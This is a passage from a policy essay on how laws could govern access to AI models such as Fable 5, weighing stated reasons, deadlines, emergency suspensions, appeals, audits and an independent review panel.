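Requiring reasons for access decisions would make some abuses harder. A provider that refused access to a competing security firm would have to name a risk, and the firm could ask whether the provider's own product met the same standard. If the government had explained its concern about Fable 5 in its letter, Anthropic could have replied at once with evidence about other models.

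A full explanation of an access decision can also help attackers, for example by describing the weakness that worried the government. Courts handle similar problems by letting a judge see evidence that the public can't. An access law could give the applicant a short explanation and the reviewer the whole file.

A deadline for deciding applications works only if the decision-maker has enough staff. If 300 people apply each month and the staff can decide only 250 applications, the backlog reaches 600 after a year and a new applicant waits more than two months. A strict deadline would then force the staff to rush. The law must also specify what happens when the staff miss the deadline, because automatic approval could give attackers access and automatic refusal would make the deadline worthless.

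In an emergency, the government may need to act before it hears from those affected. The law could allow an immediate suspension but end it after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this rule the government would have had to defend them in court about halfway through.

An appeal would help most when the decision-maker wrongly refuses someone access. A small developer would need a procedure that is cheap and takes weeks rather than years. Winning would not make up for the customers the developer lost in the meantime unless the appeal panel could also award compensation.

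Appeals do much less to address favouritism, because nobody appeals against their own approval. A rejected competitor might object, but only if it knew who had been approved. An auditor could compare a sample of approved and refused applications and publish how often similar applicants received different decisions. The audit could also look for attackers who passed the checks, because their victims have no decision to appeal against.

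Lawmakers could also set the criteria themselves, let providers check applicants, and give appeals and audits to an independent panel. Providers would do the checking because they hold the records of how people use their models. A provider would then no longer make the final decision on a competitor's access, and officials would not need to choose the provider's customers. Neither the US order nor the EU AI Act gives developers such a panel.
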